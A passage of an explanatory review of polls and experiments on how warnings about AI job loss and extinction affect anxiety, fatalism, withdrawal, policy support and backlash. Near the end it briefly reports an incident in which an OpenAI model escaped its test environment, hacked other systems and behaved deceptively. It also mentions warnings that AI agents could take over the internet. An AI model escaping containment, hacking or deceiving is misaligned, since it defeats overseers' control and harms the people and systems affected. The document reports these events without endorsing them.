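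AI also didn't top voters' concerns in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Some who chose the economy may have had AI in mind, but most voters were worried about the price of petrol and groceries.

In the 2026 elections, data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were a bigger issue than AI had been in 2024. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, and that large majorities didn't want one built in their community. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, CBS News' exit polls (2026) found that people who opposed having one nearby voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who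 won a Senate seat.

These votes are closer to observed behaviour than anything in the experiments, but they are poor evidence that warnings of job loss move people to act. People can object to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any view on whether AI will take office jobs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who thinks the opposition has more to do with people's dislike of new building near their homes than with AI. Nationally, most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. Most Republicans didn't want one nearby either, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

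## Do warnings about AI breed anxiety, fatalism or withdrawal?

Even if a warning about AI doesn't get people to sign a petition or take a course, it may make them anxious, convince them that nothing will help, or lead them to give up on things like voting or saving for old age. People can have any one of these reactions without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

Researchers usually measure anxiety by asking people to rate how worried or tense something makes them. Pollsters often ask a looser question about AI. In a June 2026 survey described in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Answers to that question don't distinguish faint unease from anxiety that keeps someone awake.

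Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever one does. Researchers can measure it by asking how far people agree with statements like "What happens to my job is out of my hands." Fatalism goes further than low response efficacy, because someone can think a particular action is useless and still believe that something else would work. Fatalists needn't be anxious, and some probably find the belief restful.

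Withdrawal means doing less. Researchers can observe it, for example by counting how many people finish a task, though they more often ask people what they intend to do. People can withdraw out of optimism as well as fear. For example, they might stop saving for retirement because they believe Elon Musk, who has said that saving for it is irrelevant because AI will create a world of abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

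### Second-hand fear

*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* tested whether people can learn second-hand to fear for their jobs. In a randomised experiment with 314 people, participants who were shown stories in which AI controls humans became more anxious about AI replacing them at work, although nothing had happened to their jobs.

The effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. Usefulness could plausibly strengthen or weaken the effect. People who find AI useful may see it as a helper, or they may conclude that it would make a good replacement, as the workers who used AI most in Hartley and colleagues' survey seem to have done. Ease of use has less to do with being replaced. But the null result for ease of use is weak evidence. If the researchers split the 314 people into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only effects of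 about 0.3 standard deviations or more, and differences between subgroups are harder to detect.

The researchers then surveyed 1,189 people and found that those who saw AI as having more control over humans were also more anxious about losing their jobs to it. This link again varied with how useful people thought AI was. The finding is a correlation, and anxious people may be more likely to believe that AI is in control.

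The stories were about who is in charge, but they also raised anxiety about jobs. A warning about one danger from AI may therefore make people more afraid of another. But the study measured anxiety, so it can't show whether the frightened participants went on to learn new skills, gave up, or soon forgot about it.

### Trust in democracy

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) studied something closer to withdrawal. They began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after the researchers adjusted for demographics, political views and attitudes to technology.

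The survey dates from April and May 2021, as Tognetti notes in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026), so it predates ChatGPT and nearly all of the warnings people hear today. Europeans were also less gloomy than some reports suggest, with an average answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale, only slightly on the pessimistic side of the midpoint, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. Distrust of democracy may also lead to fears about AI and jobs instead of resulting from them, since people who think politicians serve the rich have good reason to expect new technology to hurt workers.

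Granulo and colleagues tested cause and effect in experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Each person read about a future in which AI either replaces human workers or creates new jobs. In both countries, people who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

The size of these effects is less clear. ScienceBlog calls the British effect "very large" but gives no figure, and it also calls 3.16 "well above" the midpoint, so its adjectives need some caution. With about 600 people reading each text, a difference has to reach roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. An earlier version of the study found the same pattern in an experiment with only 400 Americans, where a significant difference would have had to reach about 0.2 standard deviations. The effects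 could therefore be anywhere from small to huge.

A huge effect would be surprising, since the average effect size of fear appeals is about 0.29. One possible explanation for such an effect is that participants answered with the future they had just read about in mind. Most people would probably predict that mass job losses would reduce their trust in government, but that prediction doesn't show that reading about job losses reduces it today.

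### What a neutral group would add

The bigger problem is that everyone read either a gloomy text or a cheerful one, so either text could have caused the difference. The Danish survey of career choices has the same problem. The table gives invented scores for willingness to engage, on a seven-point scale, under three explanations of the same result.

| Explanation | Gloomy text | No text | Cheerful text |
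|---|---|---|---|
| Gloom puts people off | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cheer encourages people | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Both texts put people off, gloom more so | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Granulo and colleagues could see only the difference between 4.0 and 4.5, which is the same in every row. But the explanations have different implications for someone deciding whether to publish a warning. If the cheerful message produced the whole difference, the warning does no more harm than staying silent.

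In a University of Vienna press release, Andreas Raff concluded that a public debate focused heavily on job losses "can have unintended side effects for democracy". That would follow if gloomy messages put people off, but the experiments had no control group and don't establish that they do. Readers may well have found the cheerful text more surprising, because people already leaned towards thinking that AI replaces workers. Battiston and colleagues, who did have a control group, found that a pessimistic speech didn't measurably reduce people's willingness to sign a petition, while an optimistic one did. Their texts and outcome were different, but the result is a reason to doubt that gloom alone makes people withdraw.

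Comparing the two texts with each other is right for some decisions, such as when a journalist has to write about AI and jobs and is choosing between two accounts of an uncertain future. But a campaigner deciding whether to issue a warning at all needs to know how its readers would differ from the neutral group.

People can also lose trust in democracy without giving up on politics. Someone who thinks the system is failing can still vote for a candidate who promises to break up the AI companies. In Borwein and colleagues' study, the Americans and Canadians who expected AI to replace workers were the most in favor of taxing and regulating it.

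The experiments also don't show that fatalism explains the result, because Granulo and colleagues didn't study the psychological mechanism. They think telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's effects on work would counteract the loss of trust. Researchers could easily test this by adding a paragraph to the gloomy text about a law that parliament will soon vote on, then checking whether readers became as willing to engage as a neutral group. If they did, fatalism would be a good explanation for the original drop.

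### What doom did in 63 countries

Climate change is probably the nearest comparison to AI, and people have argued for years about whether frightening climate messages help. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage.

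Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. They also said whether they would share on social media that eating no meat or dairy for two out of three meals could cut the carbon emissions from food by 60%. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each completed page, 333,333 in total.

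Of the eleven messages, the doom text increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. But people who read it completed fewer pages of the tree task than the control group did. None of the other messages increased the number of pages either, and several reduced it.

Helplessness may not explain why people talked more and did less after the doom message. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, a response psychologists call learned helplessness, which is closely related to fatalism. But three of the other exercises that appeared to reduce tree planting were much less bleak. One invited people to work together. Another asked them to write a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. That letter raised support for climate policy more than anything else in the study, so it seems unlikely to have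 left people feeling helpless.

An explanation based on time fits these results better. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people will spend only so much time on a survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the shorter messages increased tree planting compared with the control group. But some of the reductions remained, so time may not explain everything. The adjustment is also rough, because people who linger over a text may differ from those who skim it.

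A third possibility is that people who had agreed to share something felt they had already done enough. Vlasceanu and colleagues found little sign of this, since people who were more willing to share also planted more trees, including among readers of the doom text. The task also left more room for messages to reduce tree planting than to increase it, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages, the maximum.

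The study is decent evidence that doom messaging doesn't increase effortful action, and weak evidence that it reduces such action by making people fatalistic. It also gives reason not to trust anyone's intuitions about these effects, because academics and members of the public who tried to predict how the study's messages would affect tree planting in the US did no better than a simple rule such as "no effect".

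The results among doubters may matter more for AI. The doom text reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was up to about 65 on a scale of 100. Few participants were that doubtful, as the average was nearly 86. An audience for AI warnings would probably include many more doubters, since most Swedes surveyed in 2024 thought AI would never cause a major rise in unemployment.

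### Does bad news make people fatalistic?

People who are anxious about climate change don't generally seem to do less about it. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* cites an American Psychological Association survey in which people with eco-anxiety were twice as likely as others to say they were motivated to change their behaviour. It also cites a study by Clayton and Karazsia that found no correlation between climate anxiety and behaviour.

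Reassurance can also discourage action. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) gave people scientific evidence about climate change. Among 407 people, those whose beliefs shifted more in response to good news than bad reported less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later. But hopeful messages may also help. In an experiment reported in *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, they increased pro-environmental behaviour. The findings may be compatible, because being hopeful about what action can achieve is different from dismissing bad news.

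Fatalism has a clearer link to inaction. *The relationship of Value dimensions in Turk Society with fatalistic tendencies*, a study of fatalism and safety, cites findings that fatalistic people are less likely to protect themselves against natural disasters. Researchers who study stress also treat fatalism as a risk factor, partly because it stops people from acting or asking for help. Some of the link may run from inaction to fatalism, as when a family that can't afford to strengthen its house finds it easier to think of earthquakes as destiny.

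The fatalism in these studies is also a general outlook, which people often absorb from their culture or religion. Although the studies can show how fatalists behave, they can't tell us whether reading a frightening article makes people fatalistic.

*A wise person plants a tree a day before the end* reports interviews with Poles about their feelings on climate change. Participants became more hopeless as they learned that emissions were rising despite everything individuals and groups had done, and they concluded that humanity couldn't stop climate change, though they kept finding reasons to hope. Their hopelessness seems to have come less from the size of the danger than from evidence that the remedies weren't working. If the same is true of AI, campaigners who stress that companies have ignored every previous warning may breed more fatalism than those who predict short timelines.

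Estimates of how common climate fatalism is tend to mix it with fear. *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels*, a study of Spanish-language digital media, classified 29% of user responses as "catastrophic thinking or fatalism", a category that includes both extreme anxiety and the belief that collapse is inevitable. People who post about the climate also aren't typical of the public, and a complaint that "no one listens" suggests that the person is still trying to be heard and hasn't given up.

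### Saving, leaving university and having children

News stories sometimes describe people who have made major changes to their lives because of AI. These stories show that some people react this way, but not how many. Polls can measure how many people report a worry or a plan, but only data on behaviour can show who acted on it.

The best anecdote about saving is about an expert, Anton Korinek, the economist in Tawil's "alarmed" camp. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that he and his wife Sharon were not saving for their children's college education because they expected that the children wouldn't go. They spent some of the money on an expensive holiday. This is withdrawal from saving, but it isn't obviously fatalism, since the Korineks were planning for the future they expected.

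Their bet would be costly for a family with a smaller income. Saving $500 a month for 15 years at 5% interest yields about $134,000, which the family would not have if the children do want to go to college. Warnings of job loss are also a poor reason to save less in general, because people who may lose their wages need savings more.

Polls show plenty of worry about AI. In an October 2026 survey by the retirement company TIAA, 40% of respondents called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans, rising to 51% of Generation Z, the youngest adults. Cameron, who reported the figures in *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*, also cites a U.S. Bank survey in which Generation Z had started building wealth at 19 on average, compared with 25 for millennials. That doesn't look like withdrawal, though the comparison exaggerates how early Generation Z starts because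 its average leaves out people who will start later, such as a 24-year-old who will begin at 30.

Young people's doubts about saving also predate the AI boom. A 2022 study by the investment company Fidelity found that 45% of workers aged 18 to 35 saw no point in saving for retirement until things returned to normal (Fortune, 2022). Fortune attributed this to the pandemic, house prices, inflation, climate change and the war in Ukraine. If a 2027 poll finds that 45% of young workers see no point in saving because of AI, some of them will have had the same doubts before, for other reasons.

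The strongest evidence on saving is the Boston Fed's finding that workers who worry about losing their jobs to AI are more likely to expect to save less. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) used surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. It compared workers of similar age, income, sex and marital status, and accounted for AI use at work and whether they had already saved less that year. This makes it less likely that the finding only reflects worried workers being poorer or already cutting back, though only bank or pension records would show whether they did save less.

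There is little evidence beyond one anecdote that fear of AI makes students leave university. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* retells a Forbes story about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AI would cause human extinction, perhaps before she could graduate. The article also mentions the many students who drop out to join AI start-ups, so a student who leaves "because of AI" may be ambitious rather than frightened. Any students leaving out of fear of AI are too few to show up in total US enrolment, which barely changed in autumn 2026.

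Evidence that people are putting off children because of AI is weaker still. In polls, people mostly cite money. In the 2025 American Family Survey of 3,000 people, which The Independent reported, respondents cited finances as a reason for limiting family size twice as often as any other factor. The Miami Herald's *Young Americans say parenthood now feels like a choice* describes an April 2026 Harris poll of 629 adults who didn't want children, or more children, or weren't sure, in which 54% of Generation Z felt pressure to choose between having children and their own financial security. Fear of AI could add to these money worries, but neither figure measures how much. About 40% of parents worry about how AI will affect their children's careers, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), but these people already have children.

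Climate research suggests that fear about the future can affect people's plans for a family. *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions*, a study in British Columbia, found that people with more climate anxiety were less likely to plan to have children or less sure about having them. Political views explained part of this link. *From conception to care*, a review of 59 studies, describes the same association, especially in Europe. Both findings concern what people want or intend.

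Fear of losing one's job is closer to the AI case. *English validation of the Multidimensional Scale of Motives for Postponing Parenthood (MSMPP-18-EN)* summarises a French study by Clark and Lepinteur, who found that people who feared for their job security were less likely to have another child, but no less likely to have a first. It also notes that uncertainty sometimes leads people to have children, because doing so gives them a sense of control over the near future. If fear of AI works like other fears about job security, demographers should look for its effects among couples deciding whether to have a second or third child.

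## Do warnings of catastrophe work better or worse than warnings about jobs?

Many people who warn about AI are more afraid of extinction than of unemployment, and they disagree about how to tell the public. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where a panel discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI wiping out humankind. Researchers call this an existential risk, a term that also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

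Witte's model does not clearly predict which warning should work better. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be and would affect everyone, but nobody has lived through anything like it, and individuals have no obvious way to protect themselves. Losing a job is far less severe, but most people can easily imagine it and can think of something to do about it, such as taking an evening course.

### Can a message about extinction change people's minds?

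The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know about existential risks, has tested warnings of catastrophe several times. In December 2022 its researcher Alexia Georgiadis had 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watch a video about the danger from AI. Otto (2023) reported in *Paper Summary* that their average estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

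The test had no control group. Participants gave an estimate, saw a warning and gave another estimate soon afterwards, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Georgiadis also asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction, and counted them as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. On average 40% did, but people who have just read about AI will naturally think of it.

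In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven news items, showing each to 50 Americans. A *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth, raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. Another *Time* article raised it by about four points. Trust in the magazine can't explain the difference, but Yudkowsky's bluntness may have contributed. Chance may also have contributed, because the samples were small.

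Differences in trust between outlets may still matter. About 52% of the people who read an article from *The Economist* became more aware by the Observatory's measure, compared with about 30% of those who saw items from Fox News, which participants trusted less. But the Observatory recruited participants through Prolific, a paid-survey website whose users are more liberal and better educated than the public. A conservative audience might well have responded more to Fox News.

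The Observatory has also measured how many people name AI as a possible cause of extinction before they see any warning. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. The respondents were again Prolific users, so the title's claim about the US public is too strong, but the rise is far too large to be chance. The Observatory credits faster AI progress and a summer of widely reported incidents with AI systems. Warnings may have contributed, but these surveys can't separate their effect from that of the events.

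Warnings about extinction may mostly affect people who are new to the idea. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised counterarguments on stage.

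Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The audience was unusual because people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, though only the Harvard question asked people to assume that nobody would interfere with the AI companies. Also, the surveys asked people only after the talk how much they had known before it. People shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would make newcomers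 look more persuadable than they are.

Still, other evidence suggests that warnings work best when the danger is unfamiliar. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was small enough to be chance. Smart and Fejer likewise found that frightening messages about drugs worked best when the drug was one they had made up. If this is right, the first warning about extinction that someone hears will have more effect than the tenth, and each year fewer people are hearing one for the first time.

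### Fear against hope

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or, in the control group, no article. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it escaped human control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article concentrated on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

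The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% of people gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third as large among people who read the fear article as in the control group.

The fear article also raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for having a federal agency regulate AI, and the hope article raised it slightly more than the others. The differences between the articles on regulation could be due to chance, and with about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. So the hope article did at least roughly as well as the fear article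 on regulation, but it may not have done better.

Roniger found that readers who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation, which suggests that fear wasn't putting people off. But compared with readers of the fear article, readers of the hope article were more likely to think that regulation would work (response efficacy) and found their article more credible. These advantages seem to have made up for the hope article causing less fear. This explanation relies on correlations, since Roniger randomised the articles and not the beliefs, but it fits what Bigsby and Albarracín found for fear appeals in general.

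A pause and an agency plausibly appeal to people in different moods. Stopping work on a useful technology appeals mainly to people who think the danger is grave and nobody has it under control. Someone who has just read about promising safety work has less reason to want a pause, and in Roniger's data the more hopeful readers were less likely to support one. They could still want an agency to make sure the safety work gets done.

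Witte would probably have expected the mixed article to do best, because it combined a serious threat with reasons to think people could deal with it. But Roniger reported no outcome on which it did better than both the fear article and the hope article. This may be because a mixed article has less room for each message, leaving readers less frightened than the fear group and less reassured than the hope group.

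The fear and hope articles each made people slightly more likely to say they intended to read more about the risks and talk to others about them in the next six months.

Roniger asked readers to treat all her results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to do it. She tested many things without firm hypotheses and found it hard to choose between statistical analyses. She also wrote only one article of each type, so the articles may have differed in ways unrelated to fear or hope.

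### Which danger do people find most compelling?

Roniger's articles were all about catastrophe. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues compared catastrophe with other themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages. From each set, they picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

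Researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, and MaxDiff avoids this by making them choose. The simplest way to score a message is to take the share of people who picked it as the most compelling and subtract the share who picked it as the least compelling. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages:

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
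|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 |
| Inequality | 15 | 20 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 15 | 60 | −0.45 |

*Invented figures.*

The scores always add up to zero, so the table could look the same whether all four messages would move everyone to protest or none would move anyone. The scores can also hide a divided audience. The extinction message has a very low score, but equal numbers of people found it and the inequality message the most compelling.

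In the real survey, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. The three messages about children all did about equally well, so the subject itself seems to have been compelling.

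One weak message could still make a theme do badly. One of the mental health texts, a story about AI as a good therapist that made its user doubt what was real, was so unpopular that it lowered the whole theme's score. The other two averaged about zero. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher too, but rewriting probably won't fix a theme that does badly in almost every group.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the most potential to mobilise people. But the survey measured which texts people found more compelling, not whether they acted on them. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about one in fifteen of those who said they would sign a petition did so. People may also prefer a message because they already agree with it, rather than because it changed their minds.

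Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A warning about jobs could therefore be the most compelling of the six and still bring few people to a march.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and the survey supports the strategy they recommend. But they also believe that the extinction risk is real and that warnings about it moved them to act, so they would presumably have been pleased to find that such warnings worked on other people too.

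They suggest that warnings of extinction fail partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death, though they admit that no experiment has shown this happening with AI. They also have some evidence of behaviour, from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare after a much-publicised statement by AI scientists in May 2023, apart from a brief peak. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. Looking up a subject takes much less commitment than campaigning on it, but the contrast suggests that one real death interested people more than many warnings about a hypothetical catastrophe.

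### "Your income" and "economies everywhere"

Warnings about jobs have the advantage of being about something personal, but one experiment suggests that it is not wise to make them as personal as possible. *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing*, from the University of Florida, describes how Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd showed people a story in which AI would affect either "your income" or "economies everywhere". People who read about economies everywhere felt that the issue was more relevant to them personally.

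People who found AI more personally relevant also saw greater economic risks in it, and those who saw greater risks were more willing to share the story. But only the wording was randomly assigned, so these links are only correlations. Someone who already follows AI news will probably find AI relevant, see risks in it and want to share articles about it, whichever version they read. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how wording affects perceived relevance than of how it affects sharing.

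The result seems at odds with Golin and Rauh's, in which bad news about people's own occupations did change what they wanted from the government. But that news came with a figure, whereas a story that mentions "your income" contains no information about the reader, who may doubt that the journalist could know. A claim about "economies everywhere" is easier to believe, and readers can work out what it would mean for them. The news-story study came out in September 2022, before ChatGPT, so "your income" might sound less far-fetched now.

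A warning that uses the word "you", then, isn't necessarily more personal than one about the whole world. This may not hold for warnings of extinction, because the experiment was about the economy, where readers can easily see how the world's troubles could affect them.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics also point out that the distraction would suit technology companies, which face awkward questions about current harms.

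Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract individual readers from the harms AI already causes. They ran experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024, all in the US except for half of the May sample, which was British. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on the same topic, which was either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

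The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They didn't make people think it any less capable of causing immediate harms. If anything, those ratings rose too, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise is weak evidence once one allows for the number of tests. (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look significant by luck alone.)

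One result did suggest that catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did on a ten-point scale. But in June, with a larger sample, the rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

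Across all the groups in June, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe. Strangely, they rated the impact of the two about the same. Either many of them hadn't thought through what extinction would involve, or they read the statements as describing something milder.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But people filling in rating scales can rate every risk as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee or a research funder has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms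 less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the wider argument, that discussing existential risk distracts from immediate concerns, largely unsupported. Attention to immediate concerns hadn't declined as discussion of existential risk grew, and had sometimes grown with it. This is evidence against a strong distraction effect, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, because interest in every aspect of AI has risen since ChatGPT and present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had been talking about extinction.

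### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Some people who take extinction risk seriously want to talk first about harms the public already worries about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who argues that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". They can point to a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, where at most a couple of hundred demonstrators called for an end to the AI race.

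Fear of extinction seems to have little influence on voters' political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that ended in early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about two points of that 6% came from people who expected extinction, which means that roughly 7% of them named AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for the gap.

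Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules made in response to familiar harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a law that responds to chatbot-related suicides might require companies to test models before release and submit to independent audits. They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. They admit that this might not happen, because lawmakers could stop at age limits on chatbots.

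Soares, on the other hand, thinks people should state plainly the danger that worries them. He argues that campaigners often talk about something else, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, because they think it sounds more respectable. In his view, listeners notice their embarrassment and conclude that the real worry must be silly. Talking about substitute dangers also takes up time and confuses potential allies about what the campaign is for.

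His example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. He thinks politicians didn't understand that it was about extinction and saw it as an attempt to rig the rules of a normal young industry. He recalls thinking that a bill openly aimed at preventing extinction would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many more chances there will be to pass a law, and people who expect superintelligence soon may expect few.

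Some of the experiments support Soares. The blunt *Time* article raised people's estimates more than any other item in the Observatory's April 2023 test, the talk at Harvard shifted newcomers' views, and Roniger's fear article raised support for a pause more than her gentler ones. But all of this evidence concerns beliefs and stated support, mostly minutes after the message, and Jain's poll suggests that believing in the danger isn't enough to make it a priority. The MaxDiff survey is also weaker evidence against Soares than it looks, because a minority who find extinction the most compelling reason to act could help a campaign more than a majority who mildly prefer to hear about jobs.

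The two approaches can be combined. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to catastrophe and finally to new rules. In July it used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to try to make catastrophe believable, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives.

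In August the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer dismissed catastrophe as implausible fearmongering. As with the jump in searches after the suicide, a real event seems to have affected people in a way that predictions couldn't.

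These are only focus groups, though. Engagious published no scores or participant numbers and didn't reveal who commissioned the research. The August script also differed in other ways, for example by including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. A proper test would randomly assign people to scripts that were identical except for the incident.

Participants in the July groups also supported the policies in the script, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, campaigners for these measures don't need to convince people of the extinction risk first.

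Warnings about jobs are less useful to campaigners who want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. Worry about jobs is a reason to retrain people or tax robots, but a much weaker reason to halt a whole field of research. Anton Leicht, a commentator whom Transformer also quotes, fears that a popular movement about everything people dislike in AI would end up dropping the issue of extinction. He would rather the safety community rely on its credibility as experts and on the public's vague support for regulation than build such a movement. Researchers could test his fear by recruiting some people with a message about jobs and others with a message about extinction, then asking both groups a year later which laws they were campaigning for.

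## When do warnings provoke backlash, and against whom?

A warning about AI can make people angry as well as afraid. Some turn against whoever gave the warning, some against the companies that build AI, and some against the technology itself. Whether this is a failure depends on what the warning was meant to achieve. A campaigner trying to stop the race to superintelligence will welcome anger at AI companies, but the head of one of those companies presumably won't.

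### Anger at the warner

On Saturday 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that slowing down would be worth it. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), President Trump responded that Monday with a series of angry posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

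Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, as Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster*. His AI adviser David Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm of early September was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

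These accusations concern the warners' motives, and even if they were true, they would not change the size of the danger. Trump's point about China is better. If American companies alone slow down, a rival could overtake them. That is a real objection to Amodei's remedy, but not a reason to think the danger is imaginary.

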